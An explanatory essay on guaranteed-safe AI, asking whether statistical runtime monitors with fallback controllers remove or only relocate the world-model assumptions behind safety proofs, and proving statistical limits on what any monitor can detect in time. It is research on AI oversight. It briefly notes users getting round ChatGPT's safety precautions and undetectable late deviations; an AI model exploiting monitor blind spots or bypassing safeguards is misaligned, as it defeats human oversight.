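# Do statistical monitors of world models remove the assumptions of safety proofs, or only move them?

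## What does a safety proof about a world model promise, and what is a monitor meant to add?

Formal verification proves mathematically, rather than by trial, that a system meets a written requirement. For a program that sorts a list, the proof needs only the program and the requirement. For a self-driving car or a power grid controller, the requirement concerns what happens in the world, so the proof also needs a world model. This is a probability law, or a set of them, for how the environment reacts to the system's actions. The resulting model-conditional proof shows that the probability of harm is at most a stated number if the world model is right.

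Nobody has an exact model of a busy road. One proposed remedy is a statistical monitor that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious system when they disagree. Critics reply that this only moves the safety proof's assumptions elsewhere. Judging that objection requires knowing exactly what the proof guarantees and what the monitor adds.

### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe design

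Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research agendas that several groups were already pursuing. They argued that ordinary testing can find failures but cannot bound them, noting that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. They wanted AI systems to have quantitative safety guarantees, as bridges and nuclear plants do, and proposed three components to produce them.

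In the paper's formal definition, the world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. Returning a set lets the model cover uncertainty that has no defensible odds, such as whether a given pedestrian will step off the kerb, as well as uncertainty that does, such as how often a tyre bursts. Where there are no defensible odds, the model can list the possible behaviours without weighting them, and the proof must then hold for each one.

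The safety specification defines what counts as acceptable and assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a system with a world model. For a self-driving car, the paper suggests a "rulebook", an ordered collection of rules about matters such as collisions and traffic law. The third part, the verifier, computes or bounds that number, ideally with a proof that a small, trusted program can check. The system qualifies if the number falls in a permitted range.

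The definition requires a guarantee that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model", so a proof can remain valid when the model no longer matches the world. Suppose a proof about a car uses braking distances for dry tarmac. When the road ices over, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the road the car is on. A separate clause of the definition requires the world model to capture all future effects relevant to safety, over-approximating them where feasible. Whether the proof applies to the real road depends on this clause, which the verifier cannot check because its input is the model, not the world.

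Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so others can inspect them. They also suggest including doubt about the model in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proven safe relative to the model over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Someone still has to supply ε, and the bound falls quickly as n grows. If ε is one in ten thousand and a car makes ten decisions a second, the bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and about 37% after 10,000 steps, which is under seventeen minutes of driving.

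### The monitor and the fallback

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if any appear. They add that disabling it is not always safe, because switching off the controller of a moving car is itself a hazard. So the design needs a fallback, a simpler controller that can bring the car to a safe state. In their driving example, the fallback has a smaller specification to meet and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

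The arrangement is older than the AI proposals. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft on safety gates for learned controllers, trace one line of it to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a certified fallback and a rule for switching between them. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, an early plan for a programme at the UK's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), asked for run-time checks on whether incoming data fit the mathematical model, especially the propositions that a safety proof relies on. The programme has since changed course, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists £59m in backing and a focus on verification tools and cybersecurity. Ammann's May 2026 plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still includes run-time monitoring as defence in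 depth, an extra layer behind the proofs.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) simulates an aircraft taxiing down a runway while a neural network trained on clear mornings estimates its position from camera images. Twenty seconds into each of twenty runs it starts to rain, the estimates immediately go wrong, and every run ends with the aircraft off the runway. The proposed remedy starts with a controller that is safe as long as the estimation error stays within a stated bound, which is the part of the world model at issue here. At each time step, a monitor computes an anomaly score from the sensor data and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Sinha and colleagues set this threshold using trial runs in the new conditions. After an alarm, a fallback controller takes over, ignoring the camera network and using only the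 measurements that still work.

Their other example is a delivery drone whose fallback is to land. A drone that lands wherever it happens to be may come down in a tree or on a road, so Sinha and colleagues make the normal controller plan its route to keep a safe landing place always within reach. The fallback therefore constrains the flight before any alarm has sounded. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may depend on the same sensors or clocks and so fail together, and it therefore asks researchers to test handovers that go wrong. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) lists the feasibility of the backup and the freshness of the observations among the things to check before acting on a model's output.

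Some monitors are exact. They check, for example, whether a measured speed lies inside the range that the proof assumed, so a single reading can show that the assumption is false. Statistical monitors are for models that give only probabilities. No single observation contradicts such a model, so the monitor has to gather evidence over many observations.

### The vocabulary of testing, with a smoke alarm

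A monitor of a world model tests the null hypothesis that the model is right. A kitchen smoke alarm is a familiar monitor, and its null hypothesis is that nothing is happening beyond ordinary cooking.

An alternative is one specific way the null can be false, stated as its own probability distribution. A grease fire in a pan is one alternative, and a cushion smouldering for three hours is another. "Fire" alone is too vague to be an alternative because it does not specify how much smoke reaches the ceiling or when.

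The false-alarm rate, written alpha (α), is the probability that the alarm ever sounds even though the null is true. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check has a much higher chance of at least one over many checks. Wan and colleagues do the same calculation for a gate that tests proposed actions one at a time. With independent errors at a 5% level, the chance of at least one wrong admission is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty.

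Two further quantities depend on which alternative is true. Power is the probability, under a given alternative, that the alarm sounds within a stated time. The miss rate is the probability, under that alternative, that harm comes before any alarm. The miss rate is not simply one minus the power. A smoke alarm that reliably sounds within ten minutes has high power for a ten-minute limit, but it may also have a high miss rate if a pan fire reaches the curtains in two minutes. An ordinary smoke alarm has almost no power against carbon monoxide, however well it detects fires.

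Making a monitor more sensitive can always increase its power, but it also causes more false alarms. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) includes the limiting case, a monitor so strict that it warns on every input. The monitored system is then safe but performs badly.

A designer can calculate a monitor's false-alarm rate from the world model alone, because that rate only concerns what happens when the model is right. Calculating the miss rate requires specifying an alternative to the model.

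### How far apart are two laws?

Whether a monitor has a chance of detecting an alternative depends on how much that alternative differs from the model. Two measures of difference are standard, and a coin can illustrate both. Suppose the model is a fair coin, but the true coin lands heads 60% of the time.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For one flip it is 0.1, the gap between 50% and 60%. For a hundred flips it is a little under 0.7, because the event that separates the two coins best, "56 heads or more", has a probability of about 14% with the fair coin and about 82% with the bent one. If a monitor raises an alarm on this event, those probabilities are its false-alarm rate and its power, and no other rule based on the same hundred flips has a wider gap between the two.

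Total variation distance limits how much two laws can differ in the probability of any event, including harm. So if the true law of a whole run is within distance d of a law in the model, the probability of harm exceeds the proven bound by at most d. A slightly wrong model therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, provided the error is small over the whole run. Small errors at each step can add up to a large one, as the (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation showed.

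KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures the rate at which evidence accumulates. It is the average evidence per observation, in natural-log units, that data from one law give against another. Each head from the bent coin is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely under the bent law as under the fair one, and each tail is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. Averaging the logarithms with the bent coin's own frequencies gives

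0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per flip.

Odds of 20 to 1 against the fair coin amount to ln 20, or about 3 units of evidence. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time yields about 0.020 units per flip, so reaching those odds takes roughly 150 flips. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time yields about 0.37 units per flip and takes about eight flips. One that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 15,000, so shrinking the bias tenfold, from ten percentage points to one, multiplies the wait by a hundred. In practice, a safety monitor needs to collect enough observations before the harm occurs.

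### The combined guarantee

Now the pieces can go together. Write M for the set of laws that make up the world model and Q for the law that the world in fact follows. Let δ be the bound in the model-conditional proof, β(Q) the miss rate under Q, and η the fallback's own risk, meaning the largest probability that harm follows once the fallback has taken over. Then:

- for every Q in M, the probability of harm is at most δ + η;
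- for every Q outside M, the probability of harm is at most β(Q) + η.

The derivation is short. Harm can come before an alarm or after one. Before an alarm the monitor has changed nothing, so if the model is right the proof applies and the first route has probability at most δ. If the model is wrong, the probability of the first route is the miss rate, by definition. After an alarm the fallback is in charge, and its risk is at most η. (When the model is right, an alarm happens with probability at most α, so the second term shrinks to α × η. The larger figure keeps the two lines comparable.)

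The bound for worlds outside M holds for any monitor, even one that never raises an alarm, for which β(Q) is just the probability of harm under Q. The bound is useful to an engineer only once someone shows that β(Q) is small, which requires some claim about Q.

The term η must bound the fallback's risk in the real world, including when the model has just failed. Dalrymple wanted a backup policy whose guarantees hold in "a wider variety of situations", with somewhat worse performance, but those situations are still restricted. The fallback of Sinha and colleagues assumes that disturbances stay within known limits and that the remaining sensors read correctly. Strictly, then, both lines hold only for those Q that also satisfy the fallback's assumptions.

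What such a bound guarantees depends on what it quantifies over. Wan and colleagues prove a bound of similar form, the sum of the gate's error probabilities at each step plus a term η for the residual risk of the design-time certificate, which covers the fallback. Their bound holds for every generator, the component that proposes actions, even a hostile one swapped in halfway through. This is a strong result about controllers, but the law governing how the world's state evolves stays fixed throughout, and the certificate has to be valid for that law.

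An unconditional guarantee would be a single number b, fixed before anyone knows Q, such that the probability of harm is at most b for every Q. The combined guarantee instead gives a bound that depends on Q. Suppose, for illustration, that δ is one in ten thousand and η is one in a thousand. If the world drifts visibly away from the model, the monitor's miss rate might be 1%, and the total bound would be 1.1%. If the world behaves as the model predicts until the moment of the crash, the same monitor might have a miss rate of 90%, and the bound would be 90.1%. A single bound for all worlds must cover the worst case, so it would be close to 1 and guarantee almost nothing.

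Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 has no world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 5 has none either, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds, which makes the guarantee unconditional. They think that level of rigour may suit an engineered part such as a sensor, but they rule it out for social phenomena. The intermediate option is a guarantee that the miss rate stays below a stated figure in a named set of worlds, the covered alternatives. Critics argue that every monitored system ends up with this kind of guarantee, and that "the world is in the covered set" is an assumption of the same kind as "the model is right".

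## What exactly is the charge that a monitor only moves the assumption?

The charge was first made against world models and only later applied to monitors. In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected to the design proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that break them. He said he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety research, but objected to over-claiming.

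### The critics

Given a proof about a world model, Hatfield-Dodds would still need to be convinced that the model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. His example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the position paper, that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their output safe for humans. Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so he thought the necessary model was far beyond current science. He would rather see the effort go into threat modelling, where people list the outcomes they fear and ask why each one would or would not happen.

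In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson makes the point about proofs in general, writing that guarantees will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but nobody had proved anything about the descent itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped a correct program. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden backdoor. A mismatch is also an error in the world model, and a monitor that watches only the machine's surroundings might never detect it.

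The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich stated the objection most bluntly, in an online comment: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argued that such a proof would need a perfect account of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which situations exist, rather than from known randomness such as the roll of a die. His reasoning applies to monitors because a novelty detector compares sensor data with past data in some internal representation, and it can flag a strange object only if that representation separates strange objects from familiar ones. Dietterich does not believe anyone can guarantee that it will. If a camera system encodes a new kind of scooter as a bicycle, no statistical test on that encoding can recover the difference.

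Dietterich nevertheless wants monitoring. His 2025 talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes design as never finished. It treats safety in open worlds as a control problem in which operators detect anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions the system was designed for, and then adapt.

### The defenders' answer

Ammann, another co-author of the position paper, replied in January 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She conceded that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but gave several reasons why the guarantees can still support real claims about safety.

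The main one is sound over-approximation. A model is sound if everything it implies about the world is true, even if it leaves a great deal open. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. A proof that needs only that bound can rely on the model. She applied the same idea to viruses. Predicting how ill a particular person will become would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But to show that a virus cannot infect people at all, she argued, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and see whether any pair lets the virus in. Because the test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

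This reply enlarges the model M, which makes M more likely to contain the law the world follows but doesn't show that it does. The virus test, for instance, assumes that a virus needs one of the listed proteins to get into a cell. Enlarging M also makes it less useful, because a model that allows almost anything is certainly sound but permits almost no proofs. If a model of computer security could not tell a safe program from an attack, the verifier would have to reject both. In the comments under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be informative enough to use. That disagreement is about particular domains, and Ammann had already narrowed hers. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual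 people do.

An exchange further down the comments shows how an over-approximation can hide a guess. One reader asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Another suggested a rule that nobody can be manipulated by fewer than N bits of information from an AI, to go with Ammann's proposal to limit a contained system to one bit per use. That reader added that nobody knows a good value for N.

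Ammann's second layer is a monitor with a fallback, which she illustrates with a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The robot's simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat, the hardest part to model, by three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no proven error bound. Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when real data depart from the spring model and switch to a backup controller. The monitor then takes the place of a sound model. Nobody has shown that the springs over-approximate the rubber, so safety depends on the monitor detecting in time any case where they do not.

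Ammann's third reply is that guarantees over short periods, which Dickson had predicted would be the best available, may be enough. In the design she describes, called black-box simplex, the verifier only has to show that for the next two steps or so the system will stay in states from which the simpler controller can recover. It does not have to show that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the prediction fails, the simpler controller takes over at the next step. This makes the proof much easier and keeps errors from building up over a long forecast. The proof still depends on the model, which determines which states count as recoverable, and a car that renews a two-step proof for an hour relies on the model for the whole hour.

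Finally, Ammann repeated the position paper's point that its assumptions are at least explicit. That may make them better assumptions, but it does not remove them.

Part of the dispute was about failure rates. Dickson took the advocates to be promising a rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the position paper allows probabilistic specifications and does not rely on a zero failure rate. Ammann likewise distinguished a proof that something never happens from a proof that its probability is at most 1%. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because "at most 1%" is still a statement about the model.

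### "Entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee"

Hatfield-Dodds's reply in the comments is the first in this dispute to apply the charge to monitoring. He called planning for run-time monitoring and anomaly detection "an excellent idea", but one that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" The remark implies that a monitor can find something only if the proof does not cover the real world.

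An engineer who is certain of the model should leave the monitor out, since it could only raise false alarms, but nobody in the exchange claims certainty. Ammann's post had already listed the monitor among the "additional layers of defence beyond the model itself". An engineer who is 95% sure of the model can consistently want both a proof that holds if the model is right and a monitor for the other 5%. The dilemma does undermine the word "guarantee". A supporter of the research agenda made the same complaint, describing the agenda as one slice of "swiss cheese" among several, each with holes, and adding that the word "guarantee" does not suggest swiss cheese. Dietterich had proposed a more accurate label, "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions.

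Omohundro's defence in the same discussion shows how the assumptions move. He answered the DNA objection by saying that the synthesis machine would check each request against a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by, for example, a biosafety board, so it need not work out which sequences are safe. The proof then covers the checking and relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe. On physical attacks, he wrote that the designer needs a model of the device and a proof of security against a class of adversary. Whoever chooses that class also decides which attacks the proof will not cover.

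### The argument, premise by premise

None of these critics set the objection out formally for a monitored system. Put together, their remarks give the following argument, with M for the world model, as before, and C for the covered alternatives:

1. A monitor's miss rate is a function of the alternative. Nobody can calculate it without first specifying how the world differs from the model.
2. So a bound on the miss rate always holds over some set of alternatives, C.
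3. If the false-alarm rate is low and the bound on the miss rate is small enough to be useful, C leaves out some of the ways in which the world could be wrong.
4. Neither the safety proof nor the design of the monitor shows that the world lies in M or in C. Whoever relies on the combined guarantee has to assume it.

Therefore the monitor replaces the assumption "the world is in M" with the assumption "the world is in M or in C".

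The first two premises follow from the definition of the miss rate. Premise 3 is a mathematical claim that informal versions of the charge usually leave out. The argument fails without it, because if C could contain every alternative, choosing C would require no assumption. The obvious reason to believe it is that a world could match the model in every observation until the moment of harm, which is a late deviation. The next four sections test this premise, first directly and then against universal tests, betting martingales and conservative priors, each of which is meant to cover far more alternatives than an ordinary test.

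A long record of safe operation does not refute Premise 4, because the record is evidence about the world only for someone who also assumes that the future will resemble it. The monitor is there to detect changes in the world that would make that assumption false.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that a monitor "only moves" the assumption may mean any of these:

- (a) the guarantee is still conditional on an assumption about the world;
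- (b) the new assumption is no weaker than the old one;
- (c) the monitor gains nothing.

Conclusion (a) follows from the four premises alone. It would probably hold even if premise 3 were false, because the fallback has its own assumptions. Ammann grants that the guarantees are conditional, and Dickson and Dietterich argue for little more than that.

Conclusion (b) does not follow, and taken literally it is usually false. If the world is in M, the safety proof bounds the probability of harm before any alarm by δ, and the probability of an alarm is at most α. The total probability of harm is therefore at most δ + α, even if nothing is known about the fallback. If the world is in C and also meets the fallback's assumptions, the combined guarantee applies, and the probability of harm is at most the bound on the miss rate plus η. The monitored system therefore has a bound in every world where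 the unmonitored one had a bound, and in some others as well, so it needs a weaker assumption. However, the bound inside M is looser. With δ at 0.01% and α at 1%, it rises from 0.01% to 1.01%, unless the designer can also show that the fallback is safe there.

To make (b) hold, a critic has to add a premise, which could be that designers shrink M once they have a monitor, as in the table-tennis example. Suppose a car's first model covers dry and wet roads and forces it to drive slowly everywhere. Its makers switch to a model of dry roads only, which allows higher speeds, and add a rain detector. The old assumption was that the road is dry or wet. The new one is that the road is dry or the detector goes off before the first hard braking. A cloudburst just before a bend, too late for the detector, satisfies only the old assumption, while an ice patch that the detector happens to catch satisfies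 only the new one. Neither assumption is weaker, and which is safer depends on the weather.

The other candidate premise is that engineers may have no better grounds for believing that errors will be of a detectable kind than they had for believing the model. Hatfield-Dodds's remark about moving the problem around comes closest to this. He was asking how anyone would be convinced, and a larger set of worlds doesn't help someone who cannot tell whether the real one is in it. The real disagreement between the two sides is over this version of (b), and it depends on what engineers know in particular domains.

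Conclusion (c) requires much more, namely that every realistic way for the system to cause harm lies outside C, or that the fallback does no better than the controller it replaces. None of the critics here asserts this, and both Hatfield-Dodds and Dietterich recommend monitoring. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer is 95% sure of the model and thinks that if it is wrong, the unmonitored system will do harm half the time. The overall risk is then about 2.5%. Adding a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate, a 1% miss rate whenever the model is wrong, and a fallback risk of one in a thousand cuts the overall risk to about 0.07%. Now suppose that in a fifth of the cases where the model is wrong, the deviation comes too late for any alarm. The risk is then nearly 0.6%, eight times the previous figure but still less than a quarter of the risk without a monitor. In this example (c) is false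 by a wide margin, but the size of the gain depends on how often deviations come too late, which the monitor cannot measure. For real systems, the evidence on (c) has to come from what working monitors have caught and missed.

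## Can any monitor detect every way the world can be wrong, in time?

The relocation argument, which claims that a monitor only moves an assumption, depends entirely on premise 3. A monitor that caught every error in the world model before the error did harm would refute that premise. No monitor can do this without raising so many false alarms that the system runs on its fallback most of the time.

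For example, a warehouse robot might lift one box per step. In its world model, the gripper slips briefly and independently on 1% of lifts. A supplier then changes the packaging film, and the gripper slips on 3% of lifts. These brief slips are harmless, but they are a precursor, an observable event whose frequency departs from the model's prediction before harm occurs. The monitor counts slips, and its designer allows a false-alarm rate α of 0.1%.

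### A ceiling on power

Call the model's law P and the law that the world in fact follows Q. Let D(t) be the total variation distance between the probabilities that P and Q give to the data from the first t lifts. Whether a monitor has alarmed by lift t depends only on those data, and perhaps on a random number generator inside the monitor. So Q can give the event "alarm by lift t" a probability at most D(t) higher than P does. By the definition of the false-alarm rate, P gives that event a probability of at most α. Therefore

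power within t lifts ≤ α + D(t).

*The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions* (Hoeffding, 1956) uses an inequality of this kind to work out when two sets of distributions are too close for any test to tell apart.

After 100 lifts, the event that best separates the two films is "two or more slips". Its probability is 26% with the old film and 81% with the new one, so D(100) is about 0.54 and no monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can have power much above 54%. A real monitor that checks the count after 100 lifts does worse, because at that rate it can raise an alarm only if there are six or more slips, which happens only about 8% of the time with the new film.

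When the world model is a set of laws, the monitor must respect its false-alarm rate under each of them, so the ceiling applies to the law closest to Q. Weighted averages of the laws count too, because a monitor that rarely alarms under each law also rarely alarms under any average of them. The statistician Le Cam proved that this limit is exact. He showed that, under a technical condition, a test can have power more than ε above its false-alarm rate against every alternative in a set if and only if the averages of the null laws and the averages of the alternatives are more than ε apart (recounted in Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas, 2026, *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*).

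### The late deviation

Now suppose the new film has no effect on slipping. The gripper goes on slipping on 1% of lifts, exactly as the model predicts, until a seam in the film gives way on lift t and the box falls on someone. This is a late deviation, and the proof that every monitor misses it is short:

- Up to lift t − 1, Q and P give every possible record of observations the same probability.
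- The event "the monitor alarms before lift t" depends only on that record. So its probability under Q equals its probability under P, which is at most α.
- Harm comes at lift t, so the probability that it comes before any alarm is at least 1 − α.

With α at 0.1%, the miss rate is at least 99.9%.

The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so it covers a neural network trained on every past accident as well as a slip counter. Better sensors help with particular worlds. A camera that measures the stretch of the film might show the seam weakening, and then that world is no longer a late deviation. But in another possible world, the film looks normal to the camera too until the seam gives way.

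The safety proof caps the probability of harm at δ for every law in M, but harm is certain in a late deviation, so all of these worlds lie outside the model. Any model that supports a useful proof therefore has late deviations outside it, at least one for each possible t. To bound the miss rate below 1 − α, a designer has to exclude all of them from the covered set C, which establishes premise 3.

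For a late deviation, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1. A device that ignores its sensors and alarms at random with probability α before the first lift does just as well as the best monitor. Hoeffding noted more generally that as a statistician relaxes the assumptions behind a test, there may come a point where no rule has a smaller worst-case risk than one that ignores the data. In the combined guarantee, a single bound on harm for all worlds therefore cannot be lower than 1 − α. An engineer who wanted that bound to be 5% would have to accept a false-alarm rate of 95%, which amounts to running the fallback with the advanced controller off.

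The proof also covers deviations that leave some evidence before the harm. If harm is certain at lift t and the data from earlier lifts differ from the model's by a distance D(t − 1), then every monitor has a miss rate of at least 1 − α − D(t − 1). Suppose the new film raises the slip rate to 3% and the seam gives way on lift 101. Every monitor then misses the deviation at least 45% of the time, and the simple count misses it about 92% of the time.

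Hoeffding constructed a related case in which the failure can come at any time. Suppose the owner's model predicts an average benefit of 1 unit per lift. In the real world each lift brings a benefit of 1, except that one lift in a million brings a loss of 999,999, so the true average is zero. A thousand lifts will include the loss with a probability of only 0.1%, so no monitor that watches a thousand lifts can have power above α plus 0.1%. Making the loss rarer and larger defeats a test of any fixed length. Hoeffding showed that this works even if every distribution considered is a bell curve with an arbitrarily small contamination. An engineer who finds that the model fits most of the data closely has therefore learned little about an average that depends on the rarest events.

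### Errors that are present from the first observation

These worlds may seem contrived, since they behave almost perfectly until they do damage. We can exclude them by assuming that the observations are independent and that, from the first lift, each comes from a distribution at least some fixed distance from the model's. Evidence then accumulates from the start, and the monitor only has to watch for long enough. Can one monitor detect every such error by a fixed deadline?

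A monitor can detect every substantial error in time if there are only a few kinds of observation. For example, a slip either happens or does not, so a monitor that tracks how often slips happen will notice any substantial change. Detection is harder when there are many kinds of observation. Suppose the robot's world model lists two million situations, which are combinations of box, shelf, lighting and position, and treats them all as equally likely. Suppose also that these situations form a million pairs, and that in the real world one member of each pair never occurs while the other occurs twice as often as the model predicts. Half of the situations the model expects are then missing, so the distance between the model and the world is 0.5 for every observation, which is very large.

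A designer who knew which half was missing would need only ten lifts to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the model, because each lift doubles the odds. A designer who does not know gets evidence only when two lifts fall in the same pair, because the model predicts that half of those repeats will bring the other member. The chance of any repeat in the first 100 lifts is about 0.5%. If there is none, the lifts have exactly the same distribution as a sample from the model, averaged over all the ways of choosing one situation from each pair. By the ceiling on power, a monitor's average power over all these worlds is therefore at most α plus 0.5% after 100 lifts, and in some of them its power is no higher than that average. The expected number of repeats reaches ten, enough for odds of 1,000 to 1, after about 4,500 lifts.

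Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a general theorem of this type. The null hypothesis is that independent observations follow a single law, the model. The observer sorts them into categories, whose number may grow with the sample, and the alternatives are all laws whose category probabilities differ from the model's by at least a fixed total. Tests with exponentially small error probabilities against all these alternatives at once exist if the effective number of categories, which leaves out those with negligible probability under the model, is of the same order as the number of observations. No such tests exist if it is of a larger order. A continuous measurement, such as a position or a pressure, can be divided into ever finer categories, so no amount of data is enough to detect every law at a fixed distance from the model.

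Real problems easily exceed this limit. Algeri and Khmaladze (2024), in *On the statistical analysis of grouped data*, contrast a roulette wheel, which has 37 numbers, with a poker machine that has 15 wheels and about 20 images on each. Every roulette number will come up in an evening, but the poker machine has roughly 10¹⁹ combinations, and no experiment could observe more than a tiny fraction of them. A traffic scene is much more like the poker machine. Designers can merge categories until the data fill them, but the monitor then cannot detect errors that only rearrange probability inside a merged category.

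Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, approached the problem from the side of the test. Goodness-of-fit tests check data against a model without naming an alternative, and statisticians often treat them as all-purpose detectors. Janssen considered errors of a size that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, so that each error stays on the edge of detectability. Two errors are unrelated, or orthogonal in the mathematical sense, if evidence for one carries no evidence for the other. Janssen showed that when one takes a test's power above α against each of a collection of unrelated errors, squares these excesses and adds them up, the sum is at most

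α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1),

where K is the largest size of error considered.

With α at 5% and K at 2, this limit is about 2.5. A test aimed at one error of size 2 would catch it 64% of the time, but no test can reach 55% power against more than ten of the infinitely many unrelated errors of that size. The bound stops mattering for large errors. At K = 4 it would allow more than a million such errors, so Janssen's result is about errors that are hard to see in the available data. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) separates such restrictions from the obstacles that remain when the alternative stays fixed and the data keep coming.

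The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a popular all-purpose test, compares the observed cumulative frequencies with the predicted ones. It illustrates Janssen's point, because it has some power against every kind of departure from the prediction but mostly detects shifts in the median. Janssen advised statisticians to find out which departures the tests in their software detect best, and to choose among the tests using knowledge of the experiment. For the designer of a safety monitor, this means deciding in advance which errors are likely.

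A test can have probability one of eventually raising an alarm under each alternative, even when no deadline can be set for the alarm. In Hoeffding's example, a measurement's true average is one of two known values, and the size of the noise is unknown. No fixed number of readings is enough, because the noise might be large enough to hide the difference. A procedure due to the statistician Stein first estimates the noise and then decides how many readings to take, and it can make both error probabilities as small as one likes. But its expected number of readings has no upper limit, and Hoeffding showed that no procedure can avoid this. According to Ramdas's general condition for independent observations, a single bound on the expected waiting time, proportional to ln(1/α), can hold for every alternative only if some fixed number of observations separates all the alternatives from the model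 by a common margin.

### If no monitor could detect it, can it do any harm?

A defender of monitoring can accept all these limits and still answer that they do not matter. The defender can appeal to the limit that total variation distance puts on harm. If D(T) is the distance between P and Q over a whole run of length T, including whatever happens at the end, then

Q(harm) ≤ P(harm) + D(T) ≤ δ + D(T).

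An error that no monitor could detect over the whole run has a small D(T), so it adds little to the risk. So any error that makes harm much more likely is detectable in principle, because the harm itself is evidence against a model that gave it a probability near zero.

The argument is valid, and in some cases it settles the matter. One of Hoeffding's examples can be applied to a robot's position sensor. The world model says that each reading has random noise of variance 1 plus an unknown offset, which can take any value and change between readings. In reality there are no offsets, and the noise has variance 4. No monitor has power above α against this error, because random offsets with variance 3 would make the model's readings indistinguishable from the real ones. But the safety proof had to hold for every sequence of offsets, so it also holds for a random mixture of them, and the probability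 of harm is still at most δ. When engineers enlarge a model as Ammann recommends, they lose power to detect errors of this kind, but the proof covers those errors.

In other cases the problem is timing. The distance that limits harm, D(T), includes the moment of harm, while the distance that limits a useful monitor stops just before it. In a late deviation, the distance just before harm is zero and D(T) is nearly 1, because all of the evidence arrives as the box falls.

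How much a late alarm matters depends on whether the first harm is tolerable. Suppose the injury rate is one in 100,000 lifts according to the proof, but the true rate is one in 1,000. A monitor that only counts injuries, with α at 0.1%, needs about 1,900 lifts on average to raise an alarm, and about two injuries will have happened by then. That may be an acceptable way to learn if the injuries are bruised toes and the robots belong to a fleet that shares its data. The monitor is useless if the first injury is a death, or if the system can only fail once.

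The argument also fails if the harm never enters the data. If the new film sheds fibres that damage workers' lungs years later, the robot's observations could match the model perfectly for the whole run. D(T) would be zero over the recorded data and would not reflect the lung damage.

The remaining gap is between the best possible monitor and the one actually built. D(T) is the best rule's power minus its false-alarm rate, and a lack of alarms is reassuring only if it comes from that rule. Algeri and Khmaladze give an example with real data from Chandra, an X-ray telescope in orbit. They divided a stretch of background signal, recorded away from any star, into 750 bins with an average of about seven counts each. An earlier analysis had found strong evidence that this background is not uniform and had recommended a model with a slope, but many of the classical tests for binned data fail to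 detect any departure from uniformity.

Pearson's chi-square, the best known of these tests, adds up the mismatch in each bin without regard to which bins are high and which are low. A gentle slope leaves each bin only slightly off, by an amount that looks like ordinary noise, and the sum doesn't preserve the pattern across the bins. Algeri and Khmaladze prove that with many sparsely filled bins, no single test of this additive type can detect every small departure. A combination of many such statistics, for example their running totals across the bins, can detect them all.

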